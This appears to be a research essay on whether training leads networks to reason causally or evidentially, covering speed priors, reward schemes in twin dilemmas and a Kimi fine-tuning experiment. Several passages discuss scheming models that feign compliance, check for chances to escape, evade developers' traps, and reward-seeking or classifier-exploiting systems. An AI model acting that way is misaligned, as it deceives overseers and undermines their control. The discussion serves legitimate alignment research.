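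The commenter concludes that some family of tasks has a minimal circuit with the property on at least one member if and only if some single task has a minimal circuit with the property. Hubinger's construction gets from the family to the single task, and the converse is trivial because a family can have just one member. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general than he had presented it. He added that he would be much less confident of the assumptions in other settings, and that he had discussed learning to make them plausible for deception.

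Neither Hubinger nor the commenters in that exchange mention decision theory or make the following substitution. It replaces "is deceptive" with "reasons evidentially", which means that a circuit chooses by comparing the probabilities P(e | a) for different acts. This condition is about how the circuit computes, not just which act it picks, but the proof still works because it ends with the same circuit it started with. If the smallest circuit for some family of tasks reasons evidentially on at least one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit reasons evidentially.

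Substituting "reasons causally" gives the corresponding result for CDT. The same circuit could count as both an evidential and a causal reasoner. Suppose one task supplies a survey table, as in the kitten problem, and another supplies a simulator that takes an act as input. The smallest circuit for the combined task might compute conditional probabilities from the table in some episodes and run the simulator in others.

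The result doesn't show how often minimal circuits reason evidentially. A task made of 1,000 smaller ones would count in favour of EDT even if its minimal circuit reasoned evidentially on one of them and causally on the other 999. Hubinger needed only one example, because he wanted to know whether penalising computation could rule out deception entirely, and a single counterexample shows that it can't. But someone forecasting a network's decision theory needs to know which kind of reasoning is more common.

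### How much time scheming takes

Carlsmith considers how much speed might matter in more typical cases. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training will serve its long-range goal, and it has to keep checking whether it is time to escape or take power. If it also undermines its developers in the meantime, it has to plan that and avoid getting caught. A model whose goal is simply what training rewards can skip this reasoning.

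Those most worried about scheming tend to think it takes little extra computation. A capable model might only need to notice that complying now will serve its goals later. Carlsmith finds this plausible for the decision to comply, but less so for checking whether an opportunity to defect is real, which may be hard if developers keep setting traps. He compares the schemer to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police constantly try to tempt people into plotting. But a schemer doesn't have to undermine its developers in the meantime, and one that doesn't can behave just like an honest model until an obvious opportunity arises.

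For a rough estimate, Carlsmith imagines a network that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of them, that is about 0.1 per cent of the computation. He generously estimated that a schemer's simpler goal saves a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001 per cent. He therefore guesses that the speed disadvantage outweighs the simplicity advantage, though nobody knows how much a given share of the steps matters in training compared with the same share of the parameters. He also thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter next to factors such as how early the developers stop training.

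Hubinger notes in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that a deceptive model with memory would need less extra computation time, because it could store what training rewards and then only have to look it up. Carlsmith adds that once the conclusion "do well in training" is stored and produces good behaviour, SGD might keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, so the model would no longer be scheming.

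### Storing the answer about copies

A network could learn a conclusion about copies as a habit in the same way. With the payoffs given at the beginning, an EDT agent must recognise the other player as a copy, estimate the probability q that it will act the same way, calculate 2q − 1 and 2 − 2q, and pick the act with the larger value. A network that has stored "cooperate with copies" only needs to recognise the copy. If training includes only exact copies and these payoffs, both procedures get the same reward on every example, so any preference for speed favours the stored response.

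This doesn't help CDT, because "Defect in games like this" is also a faster rule than working out 2p − 1 and 2p and comparing them. Speed therefore favours a stored response over both theories, but it doesn't determine which response the network stores.

A stored response and a derivation can lead to different choices in cases that training left out. If a copy will match the agent's choice only 60 per cent of the time, cooperating has an expected value of 0.2 points and defecting 0.8, so EDT defects. A network with a stored response still cooperates, as long as it recognises the other player as a copy. EDT also defects, even against an exact twin, if cooperating takes three points from the player instead of one and still gives the other player two, because two cooperating copies then lose a point each. A network that has learned to cooperate with copies may still cooperate. The same network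 would have no stored answer to the blackmail letter.

Hubinger has a similar example about balls bouncing in a box, where nearly every collision in training is between close neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of balls, which takes 4,950 checks for 100 balls. If each ball has six neighbours, a program that checks only neighbouring pairs needs 300. A speed prior favours the second program, which fails once the balls start to mix. Hubinger concedes that training with a speed prior could still produce the general rule if the training data included enough mixing. Similarly, training on imperfect copies and a range of payoffs would make "cooperate with copies" a less successful response.

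More variety also makes stored responses longer. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 post, considers whether a program gets a smaller total penalty for length and running time by storing a useful fact or by working it out again each time. It tentatively suggests that storing is usually better, since working a fact out by search means considering several other candidates along the way. The answer depends on how many facts there are and how much weight the prior gives to length relative to time.

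Suppose a response to one type of situation takes 20 bits to store and ten steps to carry out, while a derivation that covers every type takes 60 bits and 100 steps. If each doubling of time counts as one bit, stored responses total fewer bits for up to three types, and the derivation totals fewer for four or more. If each step counts as one bit, stored responses total fewer bits for up to seven types. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real conversion rate between time and bits. But the example shows that a speed prior need not favour a stored response over a decision theory if training includes many kinds of Newcomb-like problem.

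### Whether time costs anything in training

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and makes one forward pass through its layers for each token. In a standard network, the pass takes the same number of steps whatever the input. A computation that needs only twelve of the layers takes as long as one that needs them all, so the architecture limits serial computation without penalizing its use within that limit.

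In the dispute over counting arguments, Belrose argued that neither speed priors nor circuit priors apply to a network, because its size is also fixed. Hubinger answered that one can easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size. That may make the formal arguments work, but if all the candidates also take the same time to run, a preference for speed gives no reason to favor one over another.

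Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate how much serial computation a forward pass allows by counting the simple operations that have to happen one after another. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because one can add both pairs at the same time and then add the results. The smallest of the Gemma 3 models they examined has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest at most 11,662. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different definition and find no open model with written reasoning that is deeper than 17,000. They also report that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

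Comparing two acts against a twin takes only a few arithmetic operations, so a derivation could easily fit into one pass if the network already knew how similar the twin was. Working out the similarity might take much longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some planning problems, and they expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do a lot of planning in a single pass.

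Even with a fixed number of layers, slow reasoning could reduce reward if it took up layers needed for other work. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied how two older families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, used their layers. Skipping a layer in the second half of a network while it processed earlier tokens had very little effect on its predictions for later tokens. Those layers seemed mostly to refine the prediction of the next token. The researchers also found no sign that the models used deeper layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that needed more steps.

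One explanation is that these models had unused layers, so they could have done a few extra steps of reasoning about copies without penalty. Another is that long chains of reasoning within a forward pass are hard to learn with SGD. Stored responses would then have an advantage because they are easier to learn, not because they run faster.

A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around*, a 2019 post by Hubinger, suggests why such chains might be hard to build. A basic network uses each weight only once per pass, so a loop that runs ten times needs ten sets of weights, and SGD has to build each set separately. Transformers apply the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so this doesn't let them run a loop in which each round needs the result of the last. A loop lets a short Python program run for a long time, but in a network like this a longer computation needs more weights, so length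 and speed are harder to separate than they seem in theory.

Some newer architectures work differently. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, and Sheffield and colleagues calculate its depth by multiplying the depth of one loop by the number of loops. DiffusionGemma, a language model that refines a block of text in repeated steps, can take up to 48 steps but usually stops after 12 to 16, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). When a model can stop early, quick answers save time, but training will favour them only if something in the process rewards the saving.

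### Penalties on written reasoning

Most current models can also reason in writing before they answer. Each token they write requires another forward pass, so they can follow much longer chains of reasoning than a single pass allows. Kimi's indecision about the two market stalls was an example of this written reasoning. The developer decides whether to penalize the model for such reasoning.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the usual way of penalising length. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus a small factor times the number of tokens, and a wrong answer receives nothing. If the factor is 0.0001, a correct answer that applies a stored response in 200 tokens receives 0.98, and a correct derivation of 2,000 tokens receives 0.80. If the derivation is always correct, the stored response has a higher average reward when it is correct more than about 82 per cent of the time.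 Without the penalty, the stored response would have to be correct every time to match the derivation's average reward.

Developers set these penalties in different ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with an adjustable effort setting and a penalty proportional to length. Responses that exhaust their budget earn no reward for correctness. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the penalty is stronger at lower effort levels and stops growing once it reaches a cap. The choice can affect accuracy. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), removing the penalty raised accuracy on pairs of decision problems to 61.7 per cent and made the reasoning 40 per cent longer. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the reasoning and lowered accuracy to 52.9 per cent.

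One model might learn to rely on a stored response to copies, while another, trained on the same games with a weaker penalty on computation, learns to derive the answer. A model with an effort setting might do both. One could test this by varying the setting in dilemmas against imperfect copies and checking whether the model defects against them only at higher effort.

However, penalising written tokens doesn't necessarily lead to stored responses. Sheffield and colleagues mention work on training models to carry out several steps of their written reasoning within one forward pass. Such a model might still work out its answer from the correlation between copies without writing the reasoning down.

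Longer thinking also uses up a developer's budget, whatever the reward. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* notes that a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the thinking time in each episode can run only half as many episodes. This is a good reason to limit thinking time, but a limit affects the choice between two procedures only if just one of them can finish within it.

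### Does gradient descent select for search?

Textbook CDT and EDT both work by search, since the agent evaluates each available act and picks the best. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov replies to the compactness argument for search in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objecting mainly that search uses up a network's limited supply of operations.

Vendrov doesn't think SGD selects for speed either. In the discussion below his post, he says that SGD holds time and memory fixed and favours weights with a small L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Small weights don't necessarily encode a short program or a fast one.

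Vendrov compares two game-playing systems. With its full search, AlphaZero evaluates tens of thousands of positions before each move. AlphaStar also plays a complex strategic game extremely well, but Vendrov thinks it very unlikely that it evaluates many possibilities before acting. He expects gradient descent to produce something closer to AlphaStar, and closer still to a thermostat, which responds to the temperature without comparing options. He limits this claim to search, so a network could still represent outcomes and steer towards a goal, much as a thermostat does.

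Wentworth objects that good search methods rarely list their options. By "search" he means a general method that takes a goal and returns a plan, and he points out that people solving hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agrees that people solve problems this way, but would not call it "very search-like". They therefore disagree partly about what "search" means, but also about whether training favours general-purpose methods. Another commenter expects a network to learn many heuristics and use them to make a small amount of search much more efficient.

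Vendrov's argument has less force in a twin dilemma than in chess because there are only two acts to compare. Most of the computation goes into predicting what each act would cause or be evidence for, and a network could do that with heuristics. The argument matters more for an agent that has to choose among thousands of long plans while its copies do the same. For such an agent, evaluating every plan by either theory could take too much computation, and learned shortcuts would have more of an advantage.

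When asked, Vendrov called his post and Hubinger's proof mostly orthogonal. Hubinger shows what would follow if search were the most efficient way to perform some tasks, and Vendrov denies that it is the most efficient way to perform modern tasks with modern architectures. He also says that Hubinger's question is about the worst case, while his own is about what happens by default. A forecast of a network's decision theory is also about what happens by default, so Vendrov's argument is more relevant to it, although he offers little direct evidence of what trained networks do.

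### Larger networks

Hubinger thinks the balance between speed and simplicity shifts as networks grow. A larger network has room for algorithms that use more computation, so training selects the simplest algorithm from a wider range. If he is right, a small network might store "cooperate with copies" while a large one trained on the same games learns a more general rule. Experiments on small networks would then be a poor guide to large ones.

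His evidence is double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Since the networks past the peak all fit the training data perfectly, Hubinger attributes the later improvement to their inductive bias. In *Inductive biases stick around*, he concludes that larger networks find simpler solutions. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he treats the smallest network that fits the data as the fastest, and points out that choosing it would mean choosing the network at the peak, which generalises worst.

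This is weak evidence against a preference for speed. As one commenter objects, double-descent experiments vary a network's width, which has little effect on how many sequential steps it performs. Hubinger himself grants that networks with very different width-to-depth ratios can perform equally well, so a penalty on depth need not do much harm. Another commenter says the double-descent peak disappears if training stops once performance on held-out data no longer improves, which is common practice.

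It is also unclear what kind of simplicity double descent reveals. One reader of Hubinger's post points out that a smooth function can have a long description, while a square wave, which jumps back and forth between two values, has a short description but isn't smooth. If larger networks generalise better because they learn smoother functions, that is no reason to expect their decision procedures to be shorter. Hubinger doesn't claim that larger networks have lower Kolmogorov complexity, because trained weights contain a lot of noise. He suspects that it would be lower if one could count only the "essential complexity", but nobody has a way to do that. Even if he is right, whether the causal or the evidential rule for dealing with copies is simpler still depends on what the network's world model already contains.

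## How reward schemes favour causal or evidential reasoning

The arguments from length, number and speed compare procedures that earn the same reward in training. But when a model plays games against copies of itself, CDT and EDT can earn different rewards. A developer can favour either one just by changing which copy each answer plays against, without changing the game's payoffs.

### Sixteen answers to one prompt

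A common form of reinforcement learning samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it become less likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* used this method with groups of 16 answers. Each answer's score was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15 choices.

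Suppose k of the 16 answers cooperate, and the payoffs are the same as before. A defector gets two points from each of the k cooperators and nothing from the other defectors. A cooperator gets one point from each of the other k − 1 cooperators and loses one to each of the 16 − k defectors. The scores are therefore:

defector: 2k / 15

cooperator: ((k − 1) − (16 − k)) / 15 = (2k − 17) / 15

A defector scores 17/15 points (about 1.13) more than a cooperator, whatever k is. A cooperator loses one point by cooperating, and the other 2/15 arises because no answer plays against itself, so a defector meets one more cooperator than a cooperator does. If 12 answers cooperate, for instance, each cooperator scores 0.47 and each defector 1.6, while the group's average is 0.75. Training on any group that contains both choices therefore makes defection more likely.

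But defection lowers the group's average score, which is k/16 when k of the 16 answers cooperate. A policy that cooperates with probability p earns an average of p points against itself. If a model shifts from nearly always cooperating to nearly always defecting, its average score therefore falls from about one point to about zero.

One commenter on the experiment compared this to brain damage, since training is supposed to raise the score. The reply was that standard methods improve a policy against fixed opponents. If one copy cooperates with probability p and its opponent with probability r, the first copy earns 2r − p on average. Raising p by 0.1 while r stays the same lowers this average by 0.1 points, but raising both by 0.1 increases it by 0.1, because the opponent's extra cooperation adds 0.2. Each training step follows the calculation with r fixed, even though the opponents in the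 next group will also have the new weights. Causal decision theory makes the same calculation when it holds fixed whatever the act does not cause.

Training would still favour defection on average if it used the raw scores instead of subtracting the group's average, though the updates would be noisier. The probabilities of the two choices have to add up to 1, so the one with the higher score gains at the other's expense.

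### Choosing a different opponent

If the grader scores each answer against a copy that made the same choice, cooperation earns one point and defection earns none, so training favours cooperation. More generally, if the grader picks a matching copy with probability m, each choice's average score equals its expected score under EDT when the probability of a match is m. Training therefore favours cooperation if m is above three quarters, just as EDT does.

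This scheme penalises causal reasoning about the game in the prompt, where the other copy chooses separately, but not causal reasoning about the score. An agent that followed CDT, wanted a high score and knew how the grader worked would also cooperate, because its answer determines which opponent it gets.

Developers can also give both copies their combined points. Two cooperators then earn two points each, a mixed pair earns one each, and two defectors earn nothing. In the discussion of the Kimi write-up, one contributor says that AI companies probably do something like this when they train teams of agents. Cooperating adds a point to the total whatever the other copy does, so training favours it even with the opponent held fixed. A CDT agent that cares about the total also cooperates, because its act causes the extra point. We therefore can't tell from cooperation learned under a shared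 reward whether a model reasons causally or evidentially.

A shared reward doesn't always favour cooperation. In half of the Kimi prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of two. A mixed pair then earns a total of nine points and a pair of cooperators only two, so the team does best when one copy defects.

### Policies that learners can settle on

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, proved a more general result about value-based learners. These learners estimate the reward that follows each action in each situation. They usually take the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes try others. Bell and colleagues study environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as to its actions. In one of their examples, other drivers cut off a self-driving car because they know it is timid. If the car drives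 aggressively one day as an experiment, they still expect it to be timid, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it always drove aggressively.

A policy is ratifiable if no action would earn more reward than the ones it takes, given that the agent is following that policy. Suppose a learner keeps exploring, its estimates of each action's reward become accurate, and it comes to choose the actions with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues prove that if this learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. If another action earned more reward under that policy, the learner would eventually estimate it to be better and switch to it.

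In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take only the closed box. It puts 10 points in that box with probability p, and the second box always holds five. Taking only the closed box earns 10p points on average, and taking both earns five more, whatever p is. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to always take both boxes, which earns five points, although always taking only the closed box would earn 10.

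If both players follow the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, meaning that neither player could gain by changing alone. In the twin dilemma, only defection is ratifiable. A value-based learner that meets the theorem's conditions can therefore converge only to defection, regardless of whether EDT or CDT has the shorter description.

Some learners' policies never converge in Death in Damascus. In this problem, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, has already picked one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a learner that always gives most of the probability to one action can't settle on an even split.

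A learner that stops exploring can also keep a policy that is not ratifiable in this sense. Without enough exploration, the theorem requires only that the actions a policy actually takes all do equally well, and a policy that always cooperates meets this condition because it takes only one action. The group-grading scheme has the same problem, since 16 cooperators all get the same score and there is no defector for training to favour. But cooperation has to be almost perfect for this to last. The Kimi run used 32 prompts in each of 70 steps, with 16 answers per prompt, or 35,840 answers in all. A model that defected once in a thousand answers would still have produced about 36 defections for training to reinforce.

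Reward can also leave more than one stable outcome. In a coordination game discussed by Bell and colleagues, two copies of an agent earn two points each if both choose *a*, one point each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable, so the outcome may depend on the starting weights or some inductive bias. Inductive bias has less room to affect the outcome in the twin dilemma, because only defection is ratifiable.

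Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's probabilities directly, to later work. Kimi's training used one of these methods. The 17/15 calculation shows that this method favours defection too, and a commenter on the Kimi experiment makes a similar calculation for Newcomb's problem. All the answers in a group come from the same weights, so the predictor's forecast is the same for each, and the answers that take the extra box score higher.

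### Repeating what has worked

These results seem to conflict with an earlier one. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that an agent ends up following EDT if it faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats the acts that high rewards have followed. The proof is trivial, as he says, because the average reward that has followed an act is an estimate of the reward to expect given that act.

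Suppose a predictor had a 90 per cent chance of predicting each past choice correctly, with the usual $1 million and $1,000 in the boxes. People who took one box received $900,000 on average, and those who took both received $101,000. An agent that copies the more successful choice takes one box.

The learners studied by Bell and colleagues also use past rewards, but their predictor predicts the policy's action probabilities, not which action is drawn. When such a learner tries an unusual action, the prediction has already been made and doesn't depend on that draw. Its experience therefore includes cases where the act varies while the prediction stays the same, which is the comparison CDT relies on. For Oesterheld's agent, prediction and act vary together. Bell and colleagues point out that if a predictor foresees the action itself with fixed accuracy, one can model the problem as an ordinary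 one in which the environment responds only to actions. The usual learning methods should then come to favour one box.

A small change to training can change which choice the rewards favour. A commenter on the Kimi experiment asked what would happen if each answer in a group came from a different version of the weights, with small random changes. Suppose half of the versions take one box 90 per cent of the time, the other half do so 10 per cent of the time, and the predictor knows each version's rate. One-box answers then come mostly from the first half and, with Bell and colleagues' payoffs, earn 8.2 points on average. Two-box answers come mostly from the second half and earn 6.8, so taking one box now looks better. If the rates were 51 and 49 per cent, the choice would be very weak evidence of which kind of version made it, and taking both boxes would still look better.

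In the twin dilemma, this would work only if each answer were also scored against the answer of a copy with the same alterations. Otherwise the opponent's choice would be no more likely to match it, and defection would still score higher.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) also concluded that what one rewards, and how, are the most important influences on an agent's decision. They tested basic learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The learners came to choose the acts with the highest expected utility, and the researchers suggested adding techniques from causal decision theory for situations where this was undesirable.

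Another option is to have the learner evaluate whole policies instead of single acts. Bell and colleagues note that such learners usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, but say it remains to be seen how practical it is to learn the value of whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and describes an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case.

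### When the overseer has a decision theory

In all these schemes, the reward comes from playing the game or simulating it. A developer might instead have a person or another model judge how good a choice was. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, shows that the judge's decision theory can then replace the agent's.

He considers an agent that wants the highest possible score from an overseer, who tries to score each choice by the value it produces. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem again, with a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the overseer counts the money afterwards, the score is the amount in the boxes the agent took. A CDT agent then takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one, as usual. The overseer's own decision theory makes no difference, because the overseer has nothing left to estimate.

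Now suppose the overseer sees only the agent's choice and never finds out how much money was in the boxes. An evidential overseer reasons that an agent who took one box probably got the million, and gives it a score of 900,000. An agent who took both gets 101,000. A causal overseer uses the same probability that the closed box is full, whichever choice the agent made. If that probability is one half, taking one box scores 500,000 and taking both scores 501,000. With either overseer, the agent's choice causes its score, so a CDT agent and an EDT agent will both make the choice that the overseer scores more highly.

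| | Overseer counts the money | Causal overseer sees only the choice | Evidential overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT agent | One box | Both boxes | One box |

In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT and EDT agree that an agent who has taken both boxes probably has only $1,000. If an overseer who follows CDT scores the choice by that estimate, the agent will learn to take one box. To teach the agent to take both boxes, as CDT recommends, the overseer has to use an estimate she believes is wrong.

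Oesterheld concludes that a developer who wants the overseer's decision theory to prevail should have the overseer assign scores before seeing the results. These scores will be less accurate, so the agent may learn more slowly. If the overseer looks at both the act and its results, the agent's decision theory may matter as well as the overseer's, and the developer has to get both right.

The proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and a decision theory, not how training changes that theory. They also leave out games between copies, because standard causal graphs can't represent the logical connection between two runs of the same program. Oesterheld expects the results to extend to these games. For language models, the most useful lesson is that a high score for cooperation might reflect the judge's evidential reasoning rather than the model's.

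### Kimi K2.6 after 70 steps

The Kimi experiment tested whether training on twin dilemmas would change a model's general views on decision theory. The 32 prompts described racing drivers, fishing boats, satellites sharing a radio link and other situations in which the other player was a copy of Kimi. In one of the more abstract prompts, each copy wrote a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

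The experimenters trained a small LoRA update until the results stopped changing, which took 70 steps, and printed the model's answers about the two market stalls during training. At step 35, the model still wavered before deciding to hold its price. At step 70, it noted that the other vendor was an identical model, but took this to mean that both would slash their prices. It considered whether its choice could influence the other vendor, decided that it couldn't because both chose at the same time, and slashed its price.

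The change also appeared outside the games. When asked 1,000 times for its favourite decision theory, the trained model chose CDT 3.4 times as often as the original. On DTBench's 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, two moved the other way, and one moved from neither theory to CDT. If each of the 26 changes between EDT and CDT had been equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this favourable to CDT would occur about once in 190,000 tries.

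Only three of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, and three were stag hunts, in which everyone does best by cooperating but cooperation is risky. The last three were abstract. Both answers that moved towards EDT were also abstract, so the net change on abstract questions was one answer. The benchmark is good evidence that the effect spread to other kinds of dilemma, but the evidence that it reached abstract views comes mainly from the question about Kimi's favourite theory.

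Even on the benchmark, about two thirds of the answers that had agreed only with EDT still did so after training, after allowing for the two that moved towards it. Before training, when Kimi rejected CDT, it mostly preferred FDT or similar theories to EDT. DTBench's questions don't distinguish these theories, so describing the shift as "from EDT to CDT" partly reflects the labels available. The trained model still answered just under 90 per cent of the benchmark's reasoning questions correctly, so it is unlikely to have simply become confused.

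Mentioning LessWrong, an internet forum where FDT is popular, changed the trained model's answers. The experimenters asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. The original model said yes in none of 20 answers, and the trained model said yes in 18. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, both models said yes in none of 20. In its written reasoning, the trained model seemed to persuade itself to agree with most of the forum that cooperation is rational. If it held a firm view that cooperating is irrational and knew what LessWrong recommends, it should have said yes to both questions.

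The model was also told about a survey in which LessWrong users strongly preferred taking one box, then asked whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT. The share of answers favouring CDT rose from 11.8 to 25.4 per cent, a smaller increase than for the open question about the model's favourite theory.

The Kimi write-up claims only that such an effect is possible. The experimenters chose a very simple environment and a grading scheme that would make the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that mirror the twin dilemma so directly. Ordinary multi-agent training may involve far more data, but the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and noisier, and other training might easily override it. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

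A model might resist the pressure by choosing the policy that would earn it the most points if every copy in its position followed it. With the original payoffs, that policy is always to cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. But if defecting against a cooperator earns four points, a shared policy of cooperating with probability p earns 3p − 2p² on average, which is highest when p is 75 per cent. Some copies will then defect, and training will favour them. With a payoff of 10 points, as in half of the Kimi prompts, the best rate of cooperation is only about 56 per cent.

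A model that follows such a policy needs a reliable way to randomise. The experimenters expect that training would otherwise make its reasoning increasingly biased until it always defects. An outside source of random numbers would help. Developers could also tell the model to use CDT during training, hoping it would associate causal reasoning with the instruction and stop using it when the instruction was removed. The experimenters warn that this could backfire by giving training more defections to reinforce.

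### Where simplicity could still matter

All of this is compatible with the simplicity argument. Reward determines which answers training reinforces, but many rules produce the same answers, and simplicity may determine which of them the model learns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the network that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin as an example of a model that gives correct outputs for the wrong reasons. Training could have taught Kimi to reason causally, to defect in games that look like the training prompts, or to choose whatever the grader scores highly.

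Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about how to achieve some further aim. But it adds that the same considerations make various other goals plausible. A reward-seeking model would also have no fixed policy towards copies. It would defect if the grader used the other answers in the group, and cooperate if the grader used matching copies.

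The Kimi result gives the defender some support. Training rewarded defection only in games against copies, yet the model's answers about predictors and the decision theory it favoured also changed. A general preference for causal reasoning would explain this, but a narrow rule about the training games wouldn't. As with emergent misalignment, one might argue that the general rule is simpler.

A more direct explanation, though, is that training reinforced each answer as a whole, including the written reasoning that led to the choice. It therefore made causal arguments more likely along with defection. In the text Kimi learned from, such arguments often appear alongside the name "causal decision theory" and criticism of its rivals, so strengthening one could strengthen the others without any preference for short rules. This explanation also fits the LessWrong result better than a single general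 rule does, since mentioning the forum would bring up arguments for cooperation.

One contributor to the discussion of the experiment expects training that rewards cooperation to push models towards EDT, FDT and similar theories, because these are the main alternatives in a model's "prior" that support cooperating with a twin. Such a prior might come from how often people defend each theory in print rather than from the length of the procedure.

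The result counts against forecasting from description length alone. Between step 1 and step 70, the model's choices and stated views moved towards CDT, although its architecture and the descriptions of CDT and EDT stayed the same. In the formula for posterior odds, the change came from the data term. A difference in length may have made the change easier or harder, but an experiment in one direction can't show that. Testing it would require training the same model on the same prompts with matching copies as opponents, then comparing how quickly it moved towards cooperation and how far its views changed.

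A further run could test whether Kimi learned causal reasoning or just an association between defection and CDT. If the prompt states that the other copy will make the same choice only 60 per cent of the time, and the grader follows that rule, defection scores higher and both EDT and CDT recommend it. If this training made Kimi endorse CDT as much as the original experiment did, the change in its views would be weak evidence of which decision procedure it had learned.

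## Whether a network holds one decision procedure or many heuristics

Asking whether Kimi learned causal reasoning assumes that a network can contain causal reasoning as a distinct part. The simplicity argument depends on the same assumption, because a network that relies on many contextual heuristics may have no general rule to measure.

### The engine and the goal slot

Forecasters often picture a future AI as an agent with three parts: a world model, a goal that ranks outcomes, and an optimiser that uses both to find a good act. Carlsmith observes that some discussions of scheming treat the optimiser as a "goal-achieving engine" that would immediately start working for any goal placed in a separate "goal slot". In this picture, a decision theory is a setting of the engine. Changing P(e | do(a)) to P(e | a) would turn a CDT agent into an EDT agent without changing its goal.

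In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject "goal realism", the view that goals fundamentally explain an AI's behaviour. They argue instead for "goal reductionism", the view that talk of goals is only a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not find it useful to describe the result as the pursuit of a goal.

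Belrose and Pope illustrate the dispute with a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that evolution cannot select frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, because both eat equally well where most black dots are flies. He thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in replying that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

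A network that has faced only ordinary decisions is in much the same position as the frog. The act with the best effects has always been the act that is the best news, so "follows CDT" and "follows EDT" describe its behaviour equally well. There is still a fact about what the network would do in a game against a copy of itself, just as there is a fact about whether the frog would snap at a black pellet. A reductionist would try to work this out from the training data that most resembles a game against a copy, such as price wars, stories about twins or arguments about Newcomb's problem, rather than from a hidden rule.

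### What a general engine costs

Belrose and Pope also doubt that SGD would build a general engine, because generality is inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that an engine able to serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present goal, and can't specialise in ways that would help only with that goal. A general EDT engine would need P(e | a) for any act and outcome that might come up, while a network that only sets prices needs only a few regularities about prices. Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. That is a good reason for engineers not to build modular systems, but it doesn't show that a network won't develop its own modules during training.

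Even a system with an explicit search and an explicit objective may not pursue that objective very far. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for N plans for an operation. A classifier estimates the odds that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest odds. Its choices depend as much on what the language model tends to propose as on its apparent goal of avoiding lawsuits. If the model proposes a certain plan once in a billion tries, choosing among 1,000 proposals can't raise that plan's chance of being picked above one in a million.

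Belrose and Pope expect that with a much larger N, the planner would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers, because a classifier trained on records of past operations wouldn't have learned to give such plans especially good scores. This expectation depends on the classifier being narrow. If it could accurately predict the consequences of things no hospital had tried, a larger N would turn up plans that really did prevent lawsuits, and some might be drastic.

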